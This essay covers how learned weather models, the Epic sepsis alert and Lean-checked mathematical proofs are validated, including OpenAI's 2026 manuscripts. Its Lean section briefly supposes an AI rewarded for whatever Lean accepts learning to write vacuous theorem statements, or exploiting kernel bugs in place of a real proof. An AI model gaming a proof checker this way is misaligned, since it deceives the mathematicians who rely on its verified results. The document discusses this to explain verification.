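Training on squared error has a side effect. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, bringing winds of 100 knots to one and leaving the other with 20. If the network predicts x for a town, its expected squared error is

0.5 × (100 − x)² + 0.5 × (20 − x)².

The average squared error is lowest at x = 60, where it equals 1,600. A forecast that picks one town for the storm has an error of zero half the time and 6,400 the other half, or 3,200 on average. The best-scoring forecast is therefore 60 knots in both towns, even though that can't happen. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* reports that this kind of smoothing generally improves AIFS's global scores but makes it underestimate extremes.

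A second version, AIFS ENS, produces an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ slightly to show the range of likely outcomes. Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, describe how ECMWF trained it with a different measure, the continuous ranked probability score. If X and X′ are two randomly chosen forecasts from the ensemble and y is what happens, the score is

E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

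where E means the average and lower is better. In the example, an ensemble in which every forecast is 60 knots scores 40. If half the forecasts are 100 and half are 20, the first term is still 40, but the second subtracts 20. The network now does better by predicting two realistic possibilities than by blurring them together.

### A rollout beside the old model

ECMWF began running AIFS experimentally in October 2023, four times a day, and made the forecasts public. It declared the system operational 16 months later, on 25 February 2025, and kept running IFS beside it. The trial did not remove every fault, and on 27 August ECMWF released a new version to correct a problem with rain forecasts. The ensemble version became operational on 1 July 2025 after its own test phase.

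Version 2 of both systems followed on 12 May 2026. Before the switch, any user could download test forecasts from the new ensemble version. ECMWF advised users to rely only on those from 14 April onwards, which gave them four weeks of representative forecasts to compare with the existing service. It also published scores for January to March.

The new version of AIFS had to start on the same day as an upgrade to IFS, because tests had shown that the upgrade would make the old version less accurate. AIFS gets its starting conditions from IFS, and the upgrade changed how IFS estimates them. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that the old version's errors in near-ground temperature rose by up to 20% when it used the new starting conditions. The engineers fixed this by training the network further on several months of experimental data from the upgraded IFS.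 A small loss of accuracy remains in the Arctic, probably because those data included little winter sea ice.

As with the navy's change from lemons to limes, an apparently harmless change in supply made something stop working properly. But ECMWF knew that AIFS depended on these inputs and tested the combination before anyone relied on it.

Clare and colleagues also describe a fault that did not show up in the usual scores. In the Hadley circulation, air rises near the equator and sinks further north and south. The earlier AIFS represented this badly, with vertical winds too strong at the top of the atmosphere. Version 2 gets the pattern right, but the correction did not directly improve its scores. The engineers could recognise the error only because they knew what the circulation should look like.

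### What the scores show

AIFS runs four times a day, producing about 1,460 global forecasts a year. Successive forecasts share much of the same weather, so they are not independent tests, but they still provide far more evidence than exists for most unexplained systems. Hospitals, for example, adopted a sepsis alert before outsiders had evaluated it. Because IFS keeps running, forecasters can go back to it immediately if AIFS starts to do badly.

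Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports that AIFS's errors that year were typically 5–15% lower than those of IFS for most measures of the weather several days ahead. AIFS's rain forecasts were as accurate as IFS forecasts made half a day to a day later. AIFS also made fewer large errors in temperature. But a committee of ECMWF's member states noted a small drop in the skill of AIFS and several similar systems over the previous year.

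AIFS does worse than IFS in several areas. It generally makes larger errors in the strength of tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons), although it locates them much better. Lang and Magnusson found that the first ensemble version was up to 25% better than IFS's ensemble in the upper air but worse higher up, around the bottom of the stratosphere. It was also worse at predicting wind near the ground when they compared forecasts with weather station measurements, although the committee later judged AIFS better at this, especially over Europe. It sometimes predicted unrealistic cold in the mountains and traces of rain in deserts.

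Forecasts of two extreme events in April 2025 had mixed results. When a storm dropped as much as 446 mm of rain on the southern Alps in 24 hours, both ensembles warned of an extreme event but predicted too little rain, and AIFS fell short by more. In a French heatwave two weeks later, AIFS came closer than IFS to the temperatures that stations recorded.

### Removing the strongest cyclones from the training data

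Individual events like these can't show whether a network can forecast one stronger than any in its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* with a controlled experiment on FourCastNet, an earlier learned model. They chose it partly because it takes much less computation to train than its successors.

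The researchers trained one version of the network on all the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. For a second, they removed every sample in which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, roughly the level of a Category 3 cyclone. This removed a quarter of the data. For a third, they removed a quarter of the data at random but kept all the strong cyclones, to test whether having less data was a problem in itself. For a fourth, they removed strong cyclones only in the western Pacific, and for a fifth, only in the North Atlantic. They trained each version five times from different random starting points, making 25 networks, and tested them on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 with pressures low enough to count as Category 5.

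The networks trained on all the data, or on the randomly reduced data, forecast these cyclones fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated the storms' strength. The networks trained without strong cyclones failed. In their forecasts, a growing storm almost stopped strengthening as it approached the 988 threshold. If the storm was already stronger than that when the forecast started, these networks predicted it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, they predicted a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in the forecast indicated an error.

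These networks predicted the cyclones' paths, weaker storms and ordinary weather about as well as the others did. No one could have told from the global scores alone which networks would fail.

The versions whose training data lacked strong cyclones from only one ocean did much better on storms there. They predicted that every test storm would strengthen, often to Category 5, and for three of 13 storms in the western Pacific they matched the network trained on all the data. They had apparently learned from similar cyclones elsewhere. But storms outside the tropics did not help, even though the training data contained many with equally low pressure. Those storms get their energy differently, and their winds are less closely related to their pressure.

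Building more physics into the network might make its forecasts more realistic without making up for the strong cyclones missing from its training data. In a real cyclone, the pressure pulling air towards the centre roughly balances the forces from its circular motion and the Earth's rotation. FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not the network had trained on strong cyclones.

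### Record heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with IFS's high-resolution forecast. They also tested versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather adapted for daily forecasting. For each of about 244,000 grid squares on land, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind for each calendar month over 1979–2017. They then examined every case in 2018 or 2020 that broke one of these records. In 2020 there were 162,751 cases of record heat, 32,991 of record cold and 53,345 of record wind.

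Across all the weather of 2020, the learned models beat IFS on wind at nearly every forecast length, and all but Pangu-Weather beat it on temperature at most lengths. On record-breaking weather, IFS beat every learned model at almost every length, and its advantage was largest in forecasts a few days ahead or less. The learned models' forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the forecasts for each place had a soft upper limit.

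The limit varied by location. A temperature that breaks the record in Siberia is ordinary in the Sahara, so the training data contained many higher temperatures. But as with Sun's storms outside the tropics, extreme values in the data helped little unless they came from similar weather.

Testing only cases where a record was broken could unfairly favour a model that predicts records too often, so Zhang and colleagues also counted false alarms and ran a separate test on cases that the models themselves had forecast as records. IFS still performed best. The learned models also tended to miss the same events, so comparing several of them gives a weather service little protection. A better check is to compare a learned model with a physics-based one and treat a large disagreement as a warning.

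A rough calculation shows why the overall scores hardly register this weakness. The heat records make up about one in 1,100 of all the cases from 2020. Suppose a model's typical error is 2°C, but 5°C on heat records. Its overall root mean square error is then

√(0.9991 × 2² + 0.0009 × 5²) ≈ 2.005°C,

which is about a quarter of a percent worse than if it handled the records as well as everything else. Even a tiny improvement in ordinary weather would hide it.

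Neither study tested AIFS or the newer models trained on probabilistic scores. Zhang and colleagues plausibly expect those models to have similar trouble, because they learn from the same historical data. Blurring may cause some of the errors on record-breaking weather, and the newer training should reduce it. But blurring can't explain all of FourCastNet's failure, because Sun's group used the same training method for every version and only those without examples of strong cyclones failed so badly.

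### Two hurricane seasons

The United States has followed a path similar to ECMWF's. In December 2025 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) introduced a learned global model (AIGFS), an ensemble of 31 learned forecasts, and a hybrid ensemble that NOAA says combines learned and physics-based forecasts. A spokesperson quoted by TechSpot said the new models supplement the existing ones and are not intended to replace them.

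AIGFS had the same weakness as AIFS. WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* reports that the first version of AIGFS predicted cyclone tracks better than before but cyclone intensity worse. For version 1.1, the National Weather Service replaced the squared-error measure used in training, and it says this and other changes improve intensity forecasts and reduce blurring.

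The National Hurricane Center (NHC) used AI models in its live forecasting for the first time in 2025. Its staff compare every forecast with a careful reconstruction of each storm after the season. They measure skill as

100 × (b − f) / b,

where f is the forecast's error and b is the error of a simple baseline that uses only a storm's recent behaviour and that of past storms. A negative score means the forecast is worse than the baseline.

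*Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) shows that Google DeepMind's ensemble slightly beat the official Atlantic track forecasts up to three days ahead. In the eastern Pacific it beat them from two to five days ahead, in a year when the human forecasters set records for accuracy. On intensity in the Atlantic, it was about level with the official forecast at most forecast lengths. AIFS did much worse on intensity, with essentially negative skill in 2025 according to Lowry (2026) in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*. Beating IFS, ECMWF's physics-based model, would not have been enough to make AIFS useful for intensity, since Cangialosi and colleagues found that IFS had little or no skill on it that year.

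The average scores again do not reflect a difference in the most dangerous cases. In 2025, about one Atlantic forecast in ten involved rapid intensification, when a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots (56 km/h) in a day. The NHC grades these forecasts by dividing the number of correct warnings by the total number of correct warnings, misses and false alarms. The official forecasts did better on this measure than every model available at the time, including DeepMind's.

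For Hurricane Melissa, which devastated Jamaica in October 2025, NOAA reports that DeepMind's track forecasts were as good as the official ones or slightly better. But *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) found that the official intensity forecasts beat every model at nearly every lead time. The official forecasters gave almost three days' notice that Melissa would reach Jamaica as a Category 5 hurricane. They partly relied on AI to do this, and say that the new ensembles have made them more confident about forecasting rapid strengthening.

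Lowry obtained preliminary figures for 2026 from a former NHC branch chief, covering the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. DeepMind's track errors at five days were as much as 30% smaller than the official ones, and its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones. Its forecasts for Hurricane Lowell shifted a lot from one update to the next before the storm brushed Hawaii, but they were more accurate than the official ones. Human forecasters deliberately give up some accuracy to avoid such shifts, because officials find it hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that changes every six hours.

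The 2026 Atlantic season provided little new evidence on strong hurricanes. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts only one hurricane, Isaias, which reached 120 mph (about 190 km/h). Lowry describes DeepMind's forecast for Isaias as another major success, but a single storm can't show much about rare failures. The NHC published its full assessment of 2025 in March 2026, so its assessment of 2026 is probably still some months away.

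ECMWF has found a fairly simple way to improve AIFS's intensity forecasts. In *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) trained a second system to predict AIFS's errors, using cyclones from 2016 to 2024, and tested it on those from 2025. AIFS's forecast winds for 2025 were almost 29 knots too weak on average, and the correction reduced this to about 2. For rapidly intensifying cyclones, the typical error fell from around 70 knots to 23. With the correction, AIFS would be about as good as DeepMind's model at forecasting intensity, but the correction is still a prototype, and it too was trained only on past storms.

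### Why the physics model has to stay

Learned forecasts still depend on physics-based systems at almost every stage. ECMWF trains AIFS on ERA5 and on analyses from IFS, and it starts each forecast from an IFS analysis. NOAA made its learned ensemble by adapting GraphCast, which Google DeepMind had trained on ERA5, to analyses from NOAA's own physics-based system. A weather service that shut down its physics model to save money would therefore need another source of starting conditions. It would also lose a backup and an independent forecast to compare with the learned one when a record seemed likely.

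Physics models could also supply examples missing from the historical record. Sun's and Zhang's groups both suggest using them to simulate extreme storms and heatwaves for the training data. ECMWF is also working on a network, which Pinnington calls AI-DOP, that forecasts directly from observations. This could remove the need for a physics-based analysis, but a network trained only on observations would have no examples of weather more extreme than instruments have recorded.

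## A sepsis alert that hospitals adopted before outsiders had tested it

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. American hospitals treat about 1.7 million adults for it each year, and it contributes to around one in three hospital deaths. Patients need antibiotics and fluids early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that mortality rises 4% for each hour of delay. But doctors miss cases because the first signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, are also common in patients who don't have sepsis.

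A program that warned doctors of sepsis a few hours early could save many lives. Starting in 2018, hundreds of American hospitals adopted one called the Epic Sepsis Model, although no independent researchers had published a large test of it.

### How the alert spread

Epic Systems, a Wisconsin company, sells the software that many American hospitals use to keep patient records. It built its sepsis model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. According to Siwicki's interview *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the model uses 50 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results, earlier hospital visits and medication orders. Every 20 minutes it produces a score from 0 to 100, which is meant to be the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an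 alert, and Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8.

The method, logistic regression, is simple. The program multiplies each variable x by a fixed weight w, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

score = 100 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w₅₀x₅₀)).

Anyone with the model's weights can see how much each variable contributed to a patient's score, which is impossible with most neural networks. Outsiders could not easily do this because Epic owned the model. Researchers complained that it was opaque, while Epic said its customers had "complete transparency".

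Other groups had built sepsis models, but few hospitals adopted them. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that companies selling records software supplied the models hospitals used instead, because they could put an alert in the software doctors already worked in. Hospitals also had a reason to want an alert, since federal agencies judge them partly on sepsis. Karandeep Singh, who chaired a University of Michigan committee on such tools, found that his hospital had a licence for Epic's model. Epic had described the model as highly accurate, but no one independent of the company had checked.

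### A test on 38,455 hospital stays

Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues published their test of the alert in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. They examined 38,455 stays by adults admitted to Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, and found sepsis in 2,552 of them.

Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan group found 0.63.

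With the threshold set at 6, the model triggered alerts for 18% of patients but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%, according to NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. For every 1,000 hospital stays, that works out roughly as follows:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 158 | 776 | 934 |
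| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The model caught 22 of the 66 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Of its 180 alerts, 22 were correct, a positive predictive value of 12%, so a doctor would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The absence of an alert wasn't very reassuring either, because 5.4% of patients without one had sepsis, compared with 6.6% of all patients.

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which suits a team that wants to catch more possible cases, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do first (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). But the threshold was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher one would have missed even more cases. The choice of threshold also doesn't affect the AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

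Epic also pointed out that the model had flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not get antibiotics promptly. This is a better argument, because an alert could help these patients most, but the numbers don't support it. About 40% of the 1,709 patients the model missed did not get prompt antibiotics either, so roughly 870 patients in total were not treated promptly. The model flagged 21% of them, but it flagged 18% of all patients, so choosing the same number at random would have done almost as well.

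### Alerts that repeated what doctors already knew

Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from hospitals' bills and dated the start of sepsis from when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Epic had in effect trained the model to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis. Antibiotic orders were also among the model's inputs.

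A cruder program that sounded an alarm whenever a doctor ordered a blood culture, a test for microbes in the blood, would have the same fault. In a later set of Michigan records, it would have flagged 72% of the patients with sepsis but given doctors no new information. Researchers call this problem label leakage, because information about the right answer has leaked into the data that a model uses to predict it.

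Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the Epic model depended on this. They used 77,582 Michigan hospital stays from 2018 to 2020. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The researchers calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the later scores:

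| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before doctors had acted | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Since 4.9% of all the patients had sepsis, an alert that came before doctors had acted was worth almost nothing.

Leakage was only part of the reason. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not doctors' orders. Its AUC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51, probably because hospitals know less about a patient early in a stay. More than half of the Epic model's fall from 0.62 to 0.47 might therefore have happened without leakage. The test may also have been a little unfair to both models. It used each patient's highest score, and patients not treated for sepsis could have several days to reach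 a high one, while patients with sepsis often had only a few hours. The Epic model's true AUC may be somewhat above 0.47, but there is no sign that the model could give a useful early warning at Michigan.

Like the pneumonia network that ranked asthma patients as low-risk, the Epic model had learned from what hospitals did. This supports Alex John London's rule of testing a system on its exact task. The sepsis study gives less support to relying on readable models. If Epic is right that its customers could see the whole model, hundreds of hospitals adopted it even though they could see that it used antibiotic orders.

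### Whether patients did better

Hospitals want a sepsis alert to prevent deaths, and accuracy is only a proxy for that. An inaccurate alert could still help if it made staff act faster on what they already suspected. Epic has made a similar argument. In *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, its spokesperson told Becker's that hospitals using the model had reported that patients received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner and had 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis.

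The best evidence for this is a randomised trial at MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland. In *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 598 emergency patients to standard care with or without the alert, which flagged the patient's record and notified a pharmacist. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 in the other group. Over the next 28 days they spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. Doctors did not use more antibiotics overall.

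This is a good result, but it comes from one emergency department, and the trial can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of the pharmacist. A pharmacist who hears about possible sepsis can get the drugs ready sooner, even if the doctor already suspects it. According to Epic's director of nursing informatics, the trial also ended early because the system was working well. Trials that stop for this reason tend to exaggerate the benefit.

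Johns Hopkins University developed a rival, the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS). Roy Adams and colleagues reported in 2022 on its use in five hospitals over two years, as Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes. Their study was prospective, meaning that they followed patients while the system was in use instead of applying it to old records. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS screened 469,419 encounters, issued 31,591 alerts (about one for every 15 encounters), and caught 82% of sepsis cases, and that clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. These numbers are much better than the Epic model's, though not directly comparable. At least one of the hospitals had TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, which makes sepsis easier to detect but delays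 the warning.

Staff also evaluated 89% of the TREWS alerts. At one large health system using the Epic model, staff acknowledged only 13% of alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. That article gives much of the credit to the nurses and intensive-care doctors who helped design TREWS.

Among patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged, mortality was 18.7% lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when none did. But researchers had not assigned patients to a fast or slow response. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that a late response may be a sign of an overwhelmed team, whose patients might do worse with or without the alert.

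A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that busy and quiet wards each have 1,000 flagged patients, and that responding quickly doesn't affect who dies. On busy wards, 15% of patients die and staff confirm half the alerts in time. On quiet wards, 10% die and staff confirm 80% in time. Of the 1,300 patients whose alerts were confirmed in time, 155 die (11.9%), compared with 95 of the other 700 (13.6%). Mortality is about 12% lower in relative terms with a fast response, even though responding quickly had no effect. Adams and colleagues adjusted for many differences between patients, which makes a real benefit more likely, but they could adjust only for what they had measured.

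A trial that switched the alerts on for only some patients, as MetroHealth's did, would avoid this problem, but such trials are rare. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only three of 11 studies of machine-learning alerts measured what happened to patients. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group got antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% of those in the control group.

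### A second version, trained at each hospital

The version Epic released in 2022 adds up the results of many small decision trees, so it is harder to interpret than the first. Epic trained it using Sepsis-3, a standard clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can adjust it using data from its own past patients. The model still uses records of the medicines a patient has received, so leakage remains possible.

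Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including Michigan and MetroHealth, in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The hospitals had already switched their alerts to the new version and kept the old one running silently alongside it. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, where 0.5 is chance, and it beat the old one at every site. When the researchers counted only scores from before doctors had acted, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

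Most of the alerts are still false. If Michigan set the threshold to catch 60% of the cases in the study, the hospital would get about 190 alerts among 1,000 patients and find 25 of the 41 sepsis cases. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was ready, because the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the alert would catch about 42% of all cases there.

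The results are also somewhat circular, because under Sepsis-3 as the researchers applied it, a patient counts as having sepsis only if a doctor has ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to do both, and so help cause the result that counts it as correct. Wong and colleagues found no rise in the sepsis rate after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small. Patients may also meet the definition later than is ideal. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria. The study of the new version also did not measure whether it saves lives.

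Differences between hospitals were large. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare, in Georgia, needed 37. The first version's AUC also varied across the four systems, from 0.65 to 0.84, so in at least one it did as well as Epic had promised. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined earlier tests of that version covering 922,754 patients and got an average AUC of 0.65, with far more variation than chance could explain. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the alert did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. A hospital therefore can't learn much from another hospital's results and has to test the alert on its own patients.

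Many hospitals have been slow to act on the evidence. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations still had the first version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second.

### What the FDA requires

The FDA regulates medical devices as well as drugs, and software can be a device. In 2016 Congress exempted some programs that support doctors' decisions. The agency's current interpretation is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it published in January and which replaced a version from 2022. A program is exempt only if it meets all four of these conditions:

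- It does not analyse medical images, signals from a monitor or similar data.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms or clinical guidelines.
- It gives a health professional recommendations, and not a specific diagnosis or order.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the program.

Sepsis alarms are not exempt from regulation. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), use a program that analyses a patient's information to detect sepsis and alerts a doctor as an example of a device. It fails the third condition for exemption because it produces a specific diagnosis, and the fourth because people in a hurry are more likely to accept a computer's suggestions. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack can be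 exempt, but the same program would be a device if it predicted a heart attack in the next 24 hours.

The 2026 version is looser in one respect. If only one recommendation makes medical sense, the FDA won't enforce the rules against a program that gives only that one, provided the program meets the other conditions. The law firm Covington concludes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the changes are not fundamental deregulation. The FDA's document is guidance, however, and although it calls sepsis alarms devices, the FDA has not necessarily reviewed every alarm in use.

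The FDA asks for less than the explanation that the fourth condition seems to require. It recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built the program, what data they used and how it performed in clinical tests. It also recommends that the program show the doctor the relevant facts about the patient, including which are missing. A developer could supply most of this for a neural network that nobody can explain.

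A retrained model may behave differently from the one the FDA reviewed. Since December 2022 the law has allowed the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. In it, the manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If it follows the plan, it can make those changes without a new application. This would suit a sepsis model that every hospital adjusts for itself, since the FDA could not review hundreds of local versions one by one. The plan could require each version to reach a minimum accuracy on local patients, measured using only scores from before doctors had acted.

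Such a plan covers changes to the software but not changes in the patients. When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, alerts from the Epic model jumped at 24 American hospitals even though they had fewer patients, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Hospitals can detect such drift only by continuing to compare alerts with what happens to patients, and a good alert makes that comparison harder. If a doctor responds to an alert with antibiotics and the patient's organs never begin to fail, the alert will look like a false alarm in the hospital's records.

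## Proofs that a computer has checked

A mathematical proof is an argument that a statement follows from agreed assumptions, called axioms. AI systems now find proofs too long for anyone to read, but a program called a proof checker can still verify them. A correct proof covers every case its statement mentions, including extreme ones. Other kinds of validation are rarely this complete. For example, a weather service can test a learned model on thousands of past days and still not know how it will handle a record-breaking one.

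Mathematicians insist on proof because testing can mislead them. The formula li(x) estimates how many prime numbers there are below x. In 1914 John Littlewood proved that this estimate is sometimes too low, even though it has been slightly too high at every x for which anyone has counted the primes. By the rule of three, that record looks like overwhelming evidence that the estimate is always too high. The first x at which it is too low is probably around 10^316, far beyond what a computer could reach by counting.

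### How a proof checker works

About a century ago David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of statements, as Nesterov (2026) recounts in *Can AI truly prove anything?* Each statement must either be an axiom or follow from two earlier ones by a single rule: from A and "A implies B", conclude B. Checking such a list takes no insight, so a computer can do it.

Lean, a programming language and proof checker that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, uses a richer logic based on the same idea. Hilbert's rule makes a complete Lean theorem in one line:

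```
theorem step (A B : Prop) (a : A) (h : A → B) : B := h a
```

The part before `:=` is the statement that if `a` is a proof of A and `h` is a proof that A implies B, then B is true. The part after `:=` is the proof. Lean treats a proof of "A implies B" as a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, so `h a` means "apply `h` to `a`". The checker confirms that `h` accepts proofs of A, that `a` is one, and that the result is a proof of B. Lean would reject `h h`, because `h` is not a proof of A.

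A small part of Lean called the kernel does this final check, and it works the same way whether a proof has one line or millions. The check doesn't depend on how the proof was found, so not knowing that is harmless here. Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that human experts check.

Mathematicians wanted a computer proof checker such as Lean before AI systems could prove much. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck", in which no researcher can personally verify every result. AI has since made Lean much easier to use. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Mitchell Taylor (2026) explains how he checks his own papers with Lean and gives instructions for any colleague who subscribes to a leading AI model.

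### What people still have to check

Lean can't tell whether a formal statement says what its author meant. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Here is an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then a^n + b^n ≠ c^n.

The statement is false, though it looks right, because in Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept the statement itself, but the mistake is fairly harmless because no proof of it will ever pass Lean's check.

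A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is worse. Suppose someone tries to fix the problem by requiring a, b and c to be greater than 0, but types "<" instead of ">". No natural number is less than 0, so the statement is true because there are no cases to check. Lean would accept a one-line proof, and the file would appear to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. If an AI system writes both the statement and the proof, and is rewarded for whatever Lean accepts, its training favours errors of this kind. The best protection is for people to settle the statement before the search for a proof begins.

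Reading the statement can be a lot of work. According to Buzzard's Xena post, a recent formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions needed to state the theorem take up about 5,600 lines of code, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups.

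Buzzard thinks the best evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that Axiom proved it. If the definition of one exceptional group were wrong, the list would probably be missing a real group, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. But a proof wouldn't reveal some other errors, such as a definition of "simple group" that was too narrow, because that would make the theorem easier to prove.

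Someone also has to check the proof for extra assumptions. Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing part of an unfinished proof, and it lets them add their own axioms. A user could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, including the one that "sorry" adds, so this is easy to check if someone remembers to.

The kernel can also have bugs. In August 2026 de Moura published two reports on errors that could have let the kernel accept a false proof. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), he writes that AI agents are very good at finding such flaws. Some people worried that an AI system asked for a difficult proof might exploit a bug instead. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, says he has not seen an agent try this without being told to.

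Lean's developers already recommended checking important proofs with several independently written programs, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. But if Lean's logic itself were flawed, every program that implemented it correctly would have the same flaw. Breitner therefore supervised Anthropic's Claude models as they wrote a new checker, con-leche, and a proof that it can never accept a false theorem as long as ordinary set theory is consistent. The official Lean kernel checked that proof, so a sceptic could call the arrangement circular. But a false theorem could now get through only if a bug had invalidated the proof about con-leche and the other checkers also accepted the theorem.

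### The OpenAI manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased AI model, that reported progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction the other two relied on.

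About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but Xena confirms that the three withdrawn papers did not. This is very weak evidence that formal checking works, because all three failed from a single error, and a paper picked at random had a 55% chance of being unchecked anyway. The better reason to trust checked proofs is that Lean would reject a step with the wrong sign, because it does not follow from the steps before it.

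Having Lean code also doesn't mean that Lean has checked a paper's main result. Buzzard found that for about 38 (13%) of 290 OpenAI theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a full proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything. In mid-November people had yet to run all of Buzzard's tests on many of the papers, though he had no reason to expect any of them to fail.

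### A correct proof that nobody can read

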